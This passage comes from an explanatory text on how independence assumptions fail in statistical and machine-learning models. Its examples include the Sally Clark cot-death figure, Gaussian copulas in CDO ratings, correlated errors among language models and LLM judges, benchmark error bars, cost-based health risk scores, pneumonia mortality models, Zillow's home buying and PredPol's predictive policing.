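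The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring the figure is valid only if SIDS cases occur independently within families. Nobody had given the court evidence for this, and there were strong reasons to doubt it, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The Society added that the error was probably very large and made the figure more incriminating than it should have been.

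Suppose that one family in 100 has a hidden risk factor that raises each baby's risk to 1 in 200, while the risk in other families is about 1 in 14,800. The average risk is still 1 in 8,543. Even if the two deaths are independent among families with the factor and among those without it, both babies die in about 1 in 3.9 million families with two children, 19 times as often as Meadow's figure implies. Whenever risk varies between families, squaring the average risk underestimates the chance of two deaths, because the average of the squared risks equals the square of the average plus the variance.

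The Society also warned of the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which here means treating the chance of two cot deaths as the chance that Clark was innocent. Double murders are also very rare, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were. Suppose, for illustration, that a parent murders both babies in 1 in 30 million such families. If these are the only two explanations and we ignore all other evidence, the chance that both deaths were natural is 29% with Meadow's figure and 88% with 1 in 3.9 million.

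Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000, partly because the judges endorsed the 1 in 73 million figure, according to Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case*. The Criminal Cases Review Commission sent the case back in 2002, and the Court of Appeal set the convictions aside after new microbiological tests showed evidence of lethal infections in both infants. By then Clark had spent three years in prison.

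Both the assumption and the harm are documented. A better figure might not have changed the verdict, since the jury also heard medical evidence, and the case was reopened because of new medical evidence. The failed appeal is the best sign that the figure affected a decision.

### One number for a pool of mortgages

Insurers used to make the same assumption when they priced joint annuities, which keep paying one spouse after the other dies. They multiplied the two spouses' chances of survival, although the death of one can hasten the death of the other. Researchers who allowed for this "broken heart" effect found that it lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. They used a *copula*, a function that joins separate probability distributions, such as a wife's lifespan and a husband's, into a joint one. As MacKenzie and Spears recount in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2014),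 David Li, a modeller at a Canadian bank, then used copulas to model companies' defaults on their debts.

Banks wanted such a model for *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The top tranche's safety therefore depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together.

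The *Gaussian copula* links borrowers in the way a bell curve with many dimensions would. In its simplest form, each borrower i has a score

Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

where M is the state of the economy, eᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and both follow a standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to give the right chance of default, p. The single number ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. At ρ = 0 only luck matters, and at ρ = 1 everyone defaults or nobody does. For a large pool of similar loans, the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek had already worked out the chance that the share of defaults is at most x:

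Φ((√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal quantity is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The table applies this formula to loans that each have a 2% chance of default.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that more than 10% of loans default | Chance that more than half default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | practically zero |
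| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.009% |
| 0.6 | 5.4% | 0.4% |

The average share of defaults is 2% in every row, so an analyst who checked only the average would not notice a wrong correlation.

Even with a reasonable ρ, a Gaussian copula understates joint extremes, because the link between borrowers fades as events become rarer. If ρ = 0.3 and one borrower suffers a 1-in-50 misfortune, another given borrower has about an 8% chance of suffering one too, four times the usual chance. For a 1-in-10,000 misfortune, the chance is only about 0.4%. With the same ρ, a copula built from the heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a chance that levels off at about 22% as misfortunes become rarer.

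### Ratings, losses and what the modellers knew

The worst losses came from *ABS CDOs*, whose pools consisted of tranches of other securities, mostly mortgage-backed ones. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how rating agencies assessed them in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another used those ratings to analyse the pool much as it would a pool of company debt. In 2001 the agency Standard & Poor's set the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. This was probably too low, because a mortgage security already pools many loans. Pooling averages out the bad luck of individual homeowners and leaves the housing market as the main cause of large losses.

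In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion total for the crisis. A later paper, *Collateral damage*, put the eventual write-downs at $420 billion on 727 ABS CDOs originally worth $641 billion. Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on them.

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for much of the financial collapse, but the other inputs mattered at least as much as the correlation. Raising the chance of default in the table from 2% to 10% would raise the chance that more than half the loans default from 0.009% to about 1% at ρ = 0.3, a bigger increase than doubling the correlation produces. The agencies had estimated default rates from years in which house prices rose almost continuously. In *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a Harvard undergraduate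 thesis on 735 ABS CDOs, Barnett-Hart (2009) found that the CDOs performed poorly mainly because of low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007. Griffin and Tang calculated that if a rating agency had followed its own model and default standards, the CDO tranches it rated AAA, the top grade, would on average have been rated BBB, close to the bottom of investment grade.

Many users of the Gaussian copula knew its limits. In a companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears draw on interviews with 29 modellers, eight of them interviewed before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the model, and four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The fifth came closest to defending it, but said that it "doesn't have fat tails" and was trying out a copula based on the t distribution.

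They could also see that the model didn't fit. If it had been right, a single correlation would have reproduced the market prices of all the tranches of a CDO. But traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones.

They kept using it because their organisations depended on it. Traders wanted to count the expected profit from a ten-year deal towards that year's bonus, and accountants and risk controllers were far more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the model everyone else used. J.P. Morgan, whose staff had developed the standard version, did not adopt it for its own valuations until a year later, and did so because other banks had. Some firms also used software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn large AAA tranches.

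Specialists therefore knew about the assumption, but many investors bought because of the rating and never saw it. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare. Clearer documentation might have helped such buyers, but it would have done little about modellers who already knew the problem and had good reasons to ignore it.

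Assuming a higher correlation would have shrunk the AAA tranches and so changed what investors could buy. But nobody has separated the losses due to the correlation assumption from those due to optimistic default rates, poor mortgages and inflated ratings. MacKenzie and Spears also point out that the banks' derivatives departments, which used the most elaborate versions of the model, had large losses, but not large enough to sink a bank.

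### Five models, one mistake

Developers often try to make AI more reliable by asking several models and taking the majority answer. If five models each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of them are wrong together only 5.8% of the time:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and four of the five models add nothing but cost.

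Most real cases lie in between. Suppose N judges have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. The *effective number* of independent judges is therefore

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

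As N grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about 2. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to votes. If five models, each wrong 20% of the time, give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, ρ is 0.5 and the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time.

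Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies traded with one another in a simulated betting market on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone, a gap within the margin of error. Markets of 5 to 40 copies did no better.

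Some of that correlation may come from the market, since each copy saw the current price before it traded. In separate runs, the correlation for Llama was 0.59. Three other small models, Qwen2.5 7B, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, had correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.83 between runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Telling the copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

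The team also found that direct preference optimisation, the training method in the previous section, raised the correlation in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This fits the earlier calculation, in which tuning exaggerated a majority among raters. If every copy nearly always gives the favoured answer, nearly all the copies will be wrong when that answer is wrong. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where models that learned from the same web pages are especially likely to share mistakes.

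### Do different companies' models fail together?

The largest study of shared errors suggests that buying models from several companies is a less effective remedy than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, hosted by the company Hugging Face, the study compared 349 models and found that two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

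Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which is the pattern Creel and Hellman feared for loans. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But in a version where each firm could hire one person, firms using a random mix of models hired less-qualified people than firms using the latest models, whose errors were more alike. The simulation shows what shared errors could do to applicants,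 but it isn't evidence that any real applicants were harmed.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

A correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors can't show that the models share a way of thinking, because both errors contain the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who know nothing might independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions resolve as yes, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's guess adds 0.04. The correlation between their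 errors is then 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Averaging models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 still removes little of the error. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and an average of the three would too.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the site's human forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but the forecasts' growing accuracy explained the shift. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence from the models.

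The models in all three studies date from around 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, which is a reason to expect the problem in today's much stronger models, though these make fewer errors overall.

### How much agreement is too much?

Kim and colleagues' figure of 33% rests on the assumption that independent models would pick each wrong answer equally often. But question writers usually try to include a tempting wrong answer. If 70% of mistakes go to one wrong answer and 15% to each of the other two, two independent models will give the same answer to 54% of the questions they both get wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is close to the observed 60%.

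Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every claim of excess agreement depends on a chosen baseline. One common baseline uses only the models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. If the models are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of questions. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each scores 60%, so the baseline predicts 52% agreement. But they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, even if they are independent on every single question.

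To allow for this, the researchers used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. On the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement looked like random noise because questions that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The excess reappeared as the team added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the HELM data cannot show whether the models are independent, but that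 the more varied Hugging Face models do show some excess agreement, since they cluster by developer.

The choice of baseline matters to someone who wants to know why models agree, for example to decide whether different training data would help, but much less to someone deciding whether to trust a vote. Someone who knew only that five models like the two above were each 60% accurate, and assumed independence, would expect the majority to be wrong 32% of the time. It is actually wrong 42% of the time, slightly more often than a single model, because it is wrong on 84% of the hard questions. Whether we call this shared difficulty or monoculture makes no difference to the user. A developer can measure the majority's error rate directly on questions with known answers.

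### Error bars on benchmark scores

Independence also determines how precise a benchmark score looks. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the usual standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

which gives a 95% range of about 2.8 points either way. This treats the questions as 1,000 separate draws. Many tests ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Malik's warning about dependencies and cross-validation applies here too.

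The formula for judges works for questions as well. Suppose the test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.3. The 1,000 questions are then worth

1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

independent ones, and the range widens to 5.5 points either way. The same happens if an evaluator puts each of 100 questions to a model ten times and counts 1,000 results. More passages would narrow the range much faster than more questions about the same ones. When the passages have equal numbers of questions, the analyst can get an honest range by scoring each passage and treating the 100 scores as the data.

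When we compare two models, ignoring dependence can instead make the range too wide. Suppose the second model scores 73% on the same test. If we treat all the answers as independent, the range around its 3-point lead is 4.0 points either way, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, which cancels much of the variation when we subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of 0.6 between their results, the range shrinks to 2.5 points and the lead looks real. If the differences between the models also have a correlation of 0.1 within each passage, the range widens to 3.4 points and the lead is uncertain again. If an evaluator publishes only the two overall scores, readers can't tell which of these ranges is right.

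## Assuming that labels and data are independent of past decisions

Most records about people depend partly on somebody's earlier decision, unlike the questions in a benchmark, which stay the same whoever takes the test. Hospital records show how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose, and police records cover the crimes that someone reported or an officer saw. If a model leaves the decision out, its graph is missing a real causal link, and more records from the same source will not reveal the omission.

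### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by how much care they are likely to need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial model of this kind. The model used a year of insurance claims, without race as an input, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

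Cost was a proxy label for need. For the ranking to treat equally sick Black and white patients alike, cost must be independent of race given need:

p(cost | need, race) = p(cost | need)

In a graph, an arrow runs from need to cost, but no arrow runs from race to cost, either directly or through an omitted variable.

The researchers could check this because they had a large academic hospital's risk scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

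The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. An auditor who tested only the model's cost predictions would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used more emergency care and dialysis.

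All these patients had insurance, so the team considers other barriers, such as transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudice. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a commentary in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus treat access to care as an unobserved variable between ethnicity and cost. Kusner and Loftus add that several causal graphs can usually produce the same data, so a developer needs experiments or expert knowledge to decide where the arrows go.

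Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a ranking without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better model would not achieve that much, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known when a forecast is made, and only ever replaced white patients with Black patients. For a more realistic comparison, the team trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

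| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them. But changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

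Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the people who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758, and the researchers began working unpaid with the company on a version for general use.

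The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which reanalyses the same case, argues that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real target worse. A developer who has several candidate labels can compare them using a small share of the records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method that picks out the least biased label using 1,024 patients' records, about 3% of those available.

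The cost label meets the first two conditions for a harmful assumption. It also meets the third, in that healthier people got places ahead of sicker ones, but the study did not measure the later health of those who missed out.

### The treatment that made asthma look safe

Even an accurate label can mislead if it depends on how doctors treated the patient. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

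The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The model's graph had an arrow from asthma to death but none from asthma to treatment or from treatment to death.

Suppose, for illustration, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. With the same ordinary care it would kill 25% of those with asthma, but in intensive care it kills only 5% of them. If doctors send 95% of patients with asthma to intensive care, the death rate in the records is

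0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

A model fitted to these records correctly predicts 6% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 25% figure.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression because they judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They were sure the networks had learned the asthma pattern, though nobody had shown it, and they knew several ways to remove it. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody could see, such as one that would arise if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care.

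Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that error by changing a single weight by hand. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model draws a separate curve for each input and adds a few interactions. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the original rule-based system had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so the 1990s researchers had caught only part of the problem.

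Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the example, removing the term gives patients with asthma a risk of 10%, which is still much too low. Estimating their 25% risk under ordinary care would require data on patients with asthma who received it, but such patients are rare in these records and probably had the mildest symptoms. A trial that withheld intensive care at random would be unethical. If the developer deletes asthma from the data and refits the model, a related input such as wheezing may pick up part of the pattern.

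Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on the use. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep it. In the pneumonia project the pattern would have been dangerous, but the researchers found it before it harmed any patients.

### Offers that only some owners accept

Sometimes a decision determines whether an outcome enters the data. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that developers usually assume they can always record the outcome, but often they see it only after one particular decision. In the home-buying business of Zillow, a US property website, the seller made the decision.

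Zillow used an algorithm to help it make quick cash offers for homes, which it lightly renovated and resold. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and its owner knows this. Zillow's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $15,000. If Zillow offers its estimate and owners accept only offers above the true value, half of them accept. The average error among the completed purchases is

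E[error | error > 0] = $15,000 × √(2/π) ≈ $12,000

Zillow's estimates are unbiased over all its offers, but it overpays by $12,000 on the houses it buys. The model omits the cause, which is that the error in an estimate affects whether Zillow buys the house. A test that compared the estimates with the sale prices of a random sample of homes would not detect the overpayment.

Lowering every offer wouldn't solve the problem, because owners of this kind would still accept only the offers that were too high. Zillow would buy fewer houses and lose money on each. The business needs owners who will accept less for a quick sale. If they will accept $15,000 less, 84% take the offer and the average overpayment falls to about $4,300, which a fee could cover.

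Economists call this *adverse selection*, and some had warned about it before Zillow failed. In a December 2020 working paper, Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru concluded that such businesses are profitable only for houses that are easy to value and sell. Buying quickly makes the problem worse. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that it leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer relies on what the seller reports.

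Zillow gave a different reason when it closed the business on 2 November 2021. It blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" and did not mention which owners had accepted its offers (Zillow, 2021). Chief executive Rich Barton told investors on a call that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). The company had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down about $304 million on homes for which it had paid more than it now expected to get, forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021).

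Volatile prices can cause large losses even without selection. Carlson (2021) notes in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow’s real estate stumbles* that US house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021. If an algorithm extrapolates such a rise and the rise then slows, every offer is too high at once, so buying more houses does not average out the error.

Selection makes an error shared by all offers more expensive. *Free exchange* quotes a Zillow shareholder letter that listed "higher-than anticipated conversion rates" as part of the problem. It also reports a former employee's claim that the company wanted about 50% of owners to accept and that as many as 74% had done so in recent months. In the example with owners who insist on full value, raising every offer by about $9,600 increases acceptance from 50% to 74% and the average overpayment from $12,000 to about $16,200.

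Outside observers put more weight on selection. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* argues that Zillow's strategy virtually guaranteed that it would get the homes it had most overrated. Seru, interviewed in Kiger's *Flip Flop* (2021), makes the same argument but adds that Zillow bid more for standard houses than its own model predicted they were worth. A ruling in an investor lawsuit, which Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court, also mentions "manual overlays", meaning adjustments people made to the algorithm's prices. To the extent that staff raised offers by hand, a business decision, not the algorithm, caused the overpayment.

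The available figures do not separate these causes. *Priced to Sell* (2021) found that Zillow was asking a median of 6.2% less than it had paid for its 250 listings in Phoenix, which is consistent with all three. To test whether selection was important, an investigator would need the offers that owners refused and the prices at which those homes later sold to other buyers. If it was, the refused offers should be lower, relative to later sale prices, than the accepted ones.

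The write-down was itself a forecast, and probably too pessimistic. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. The investors' lawsuit continues, and Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow wants the Supreme Court to rule that they cannot sue as a class.

Zillow's losses and job cuts are well documented, but outsiders have only inferred from these results that its system made the independence assumption. Nobody has published the part of the system that would show whether it accounted for selection.

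### Patrols that produce their own data

In the first three cases, a decision distorts the records once. If a model's output also influences the next decision, the distortion can grow. Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as naturally cyclic for this reason. One of their examples of "measurement bias" is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime.

PredPol, an American company, sold software that told police which small squares on a map, about 150 metres across, were most likely to have a crime during the next shift. Its central formula is a conventional statistical model that seismologists had developed for aftershocks. George Mohler and colleagues set it out in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). For square n at time t, the expected rate of crime is

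λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σᵢ θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The *background rate* μₙ is how often crimes occur in the square without any recent trigger. The sum adds the effect of each earlier crime recorded there, at time tᵢ, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Statisticians call such a process *self-exciting*.

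If the background rate μₙ is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds 0.03 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.027, which raises today's rate by more than half. A burglary ten days ago adds about 0.011. Developers estimate μₙ, θ and ω from police records, so every term depends on which crimes the police know about.

The formula has no term for patrols, so it assumes that the chance of a crime entering the records does not depend on where officers were. Suppose two squares each have ten crimes a month. Residents report four in each square, and a patrol would discover three more. If the first square happens to have one extra report, the software sends the patrol there. The next month, the records show seven or eight crimes in the first square and four in the second, so the patrol returns to the first, and the second never gets the patrol that could show that both have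 the same amount of crime.

If the patrol deters four crimes for every three it discovers, however, the recorded count may fall and the software may send the officers elsewhere. Which effect dominates depends on the offence, because police learn of most burglaries from victims but find most drug offences by looking for them.

In a simulation for *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When the researchers assumed that patrols raised recorded crime in targeted places by 20%, the algorithm rated crime there as increasingly likely.

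Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Their simplest model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Every long-run split of patrols between the districts is then equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols purely because of early luck. If one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually receives almost all the patrols.

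Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in the district with more crime. If one district has twice as much crime as the other and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the ratio of patrols typically reaches ten to one after roughly a thousand discoveries. If it has only 10% more crime, reaching that ratio takes more discoveries than any city will ever make. Biased or unlucky early records are therefore the greater danger when districts have similar crime rates.

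Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction, which gives a discovery less weight the more likely the police were to patrol that district. If officers spend 80% of their days in one district and find eight crimes, and 20% in another and find two, dividing each count by the share of days gives ten for both. The correction requires some patrols in every district, because a district that officers never visit produces no discoveries to reweight. Kilbertus similarly proposes that systems learn from decisions that include some randomness. Ensign's team found that crimes reported by residents weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it without a correction.

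PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that it used only the type, place and time of crimes, mostly reported by victims, and that it did not use arrests or forecast drug offences. This is a good answer to the Oakland simulation, which applied the company's formula to data the company said it avoided. But it does not fully address the criticism, because people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police, and officers on patrol can record other offences too.

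Field trials give the software some support. Mohler and colleagues tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and the researchers estimated that patrols guided by it reduced crime by 7.4% on average. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues followed up on the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed the analysts.

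That result shows the software was no worse than the analysts on this measure. The analysts worked from police records too, so both could have sent officers to the wrong places for the same reason. Neither study was designed to detect a loop that builds up over years. To detect one, a police force would have to patrol some squares at random and compare what officers found there with the forecasts.

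The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost of the pandemic. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took over parts of the business. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

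The assumption can be seen in the published formula, and the simulations show that correcting it would send patrols to different places. But nobody appears to have traced a particular stop or arrest to the feedback loop. To do so, an investigator would need the forecasts, the patrol logs and a record of how the police learned of each crime.

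## How to audit a model's assumptions

To audit a model's assumptions, an investigator works out what must be true for people to use the output as they do, then checks as much of it as possible. An ordinary accuracy test can't do this. The model that ranked patients by future cost predicted cost well, and the mistake lay in treating cost as need. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the model down as a graph and a set of formulas, along with the data cleaning and the software defaults.
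2. State each assumption as a premise for a conclusion that somebody draws from the output.
3. Test the assumptions that the records can contradict.
4. Where several options remain reasonable, refit the model with each and see which decisions change.
5. Where there are no data, calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion.
6. Record the result, including who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

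Software defaults belong in the first step because analysts often don't notice them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a guide for social scientists, found such implicit decisions in all three of its case studies, including a default way of handling models that fail to converge.

The table applies the procedure to the hospital's length-of-stay model. The figures come from earlier examples, except for the correlation in the third row and the shares in the fifth, which are invented.

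| Assumption | Conclusion that depends on it | Check | Result to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient has the same daily chance of going home | "We need few beds for very long stays" | Simulate stays and compare the longest with the records | Fails: about 55 days simulated, 272 real |
| A broken hip adds the same number of days at any age | "An 80-year-old with a broken hip will stay 12.5 days" | Average the errors for each combination of age and hip | Fails: the forecast is 1.5 days too short |
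| Two stays by one patient are unrelated | "We know the model's accuracy precisely" | Correlate the errors for first and second stays | Fails: correlation of 0.3 |
| The effect of age continues in a straight line after 60 | "A 90-year-old will stay 8 days" | Refit with other curves | Unsettled: 2, 8 or 14 days |
| Age is unrelated to help at home | "Older patients stay longer because they recover more slowly" | Calculate how much a lack of help would have to matter | Holds in part unless a lack of help adds 10 days or more |
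| The recorded stay shows how long the patient needed care | "Patients with short forecasts need less care" | Look for days on which discharges pile up | Fails in rehabilitation: a spike on day 20 |

### Premises and conclusions

The second column addresses a weakness in how practitioners record assumptions. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 people who work on machine-learning systems, including engineers, data scientists and managers, and asked them to comment on passages from the documentation of three language models. Most participants listed the assumptions they found without saying what each one supported. At work, they noted assumptions in change logs or requirement documents and rarely updated the entries after acting on them. One technical lead reduced assumptions to short statements and then forgot the thinking behind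 them. A lead data scientist treated the safety reports that come with language models as just "terms and conditions".

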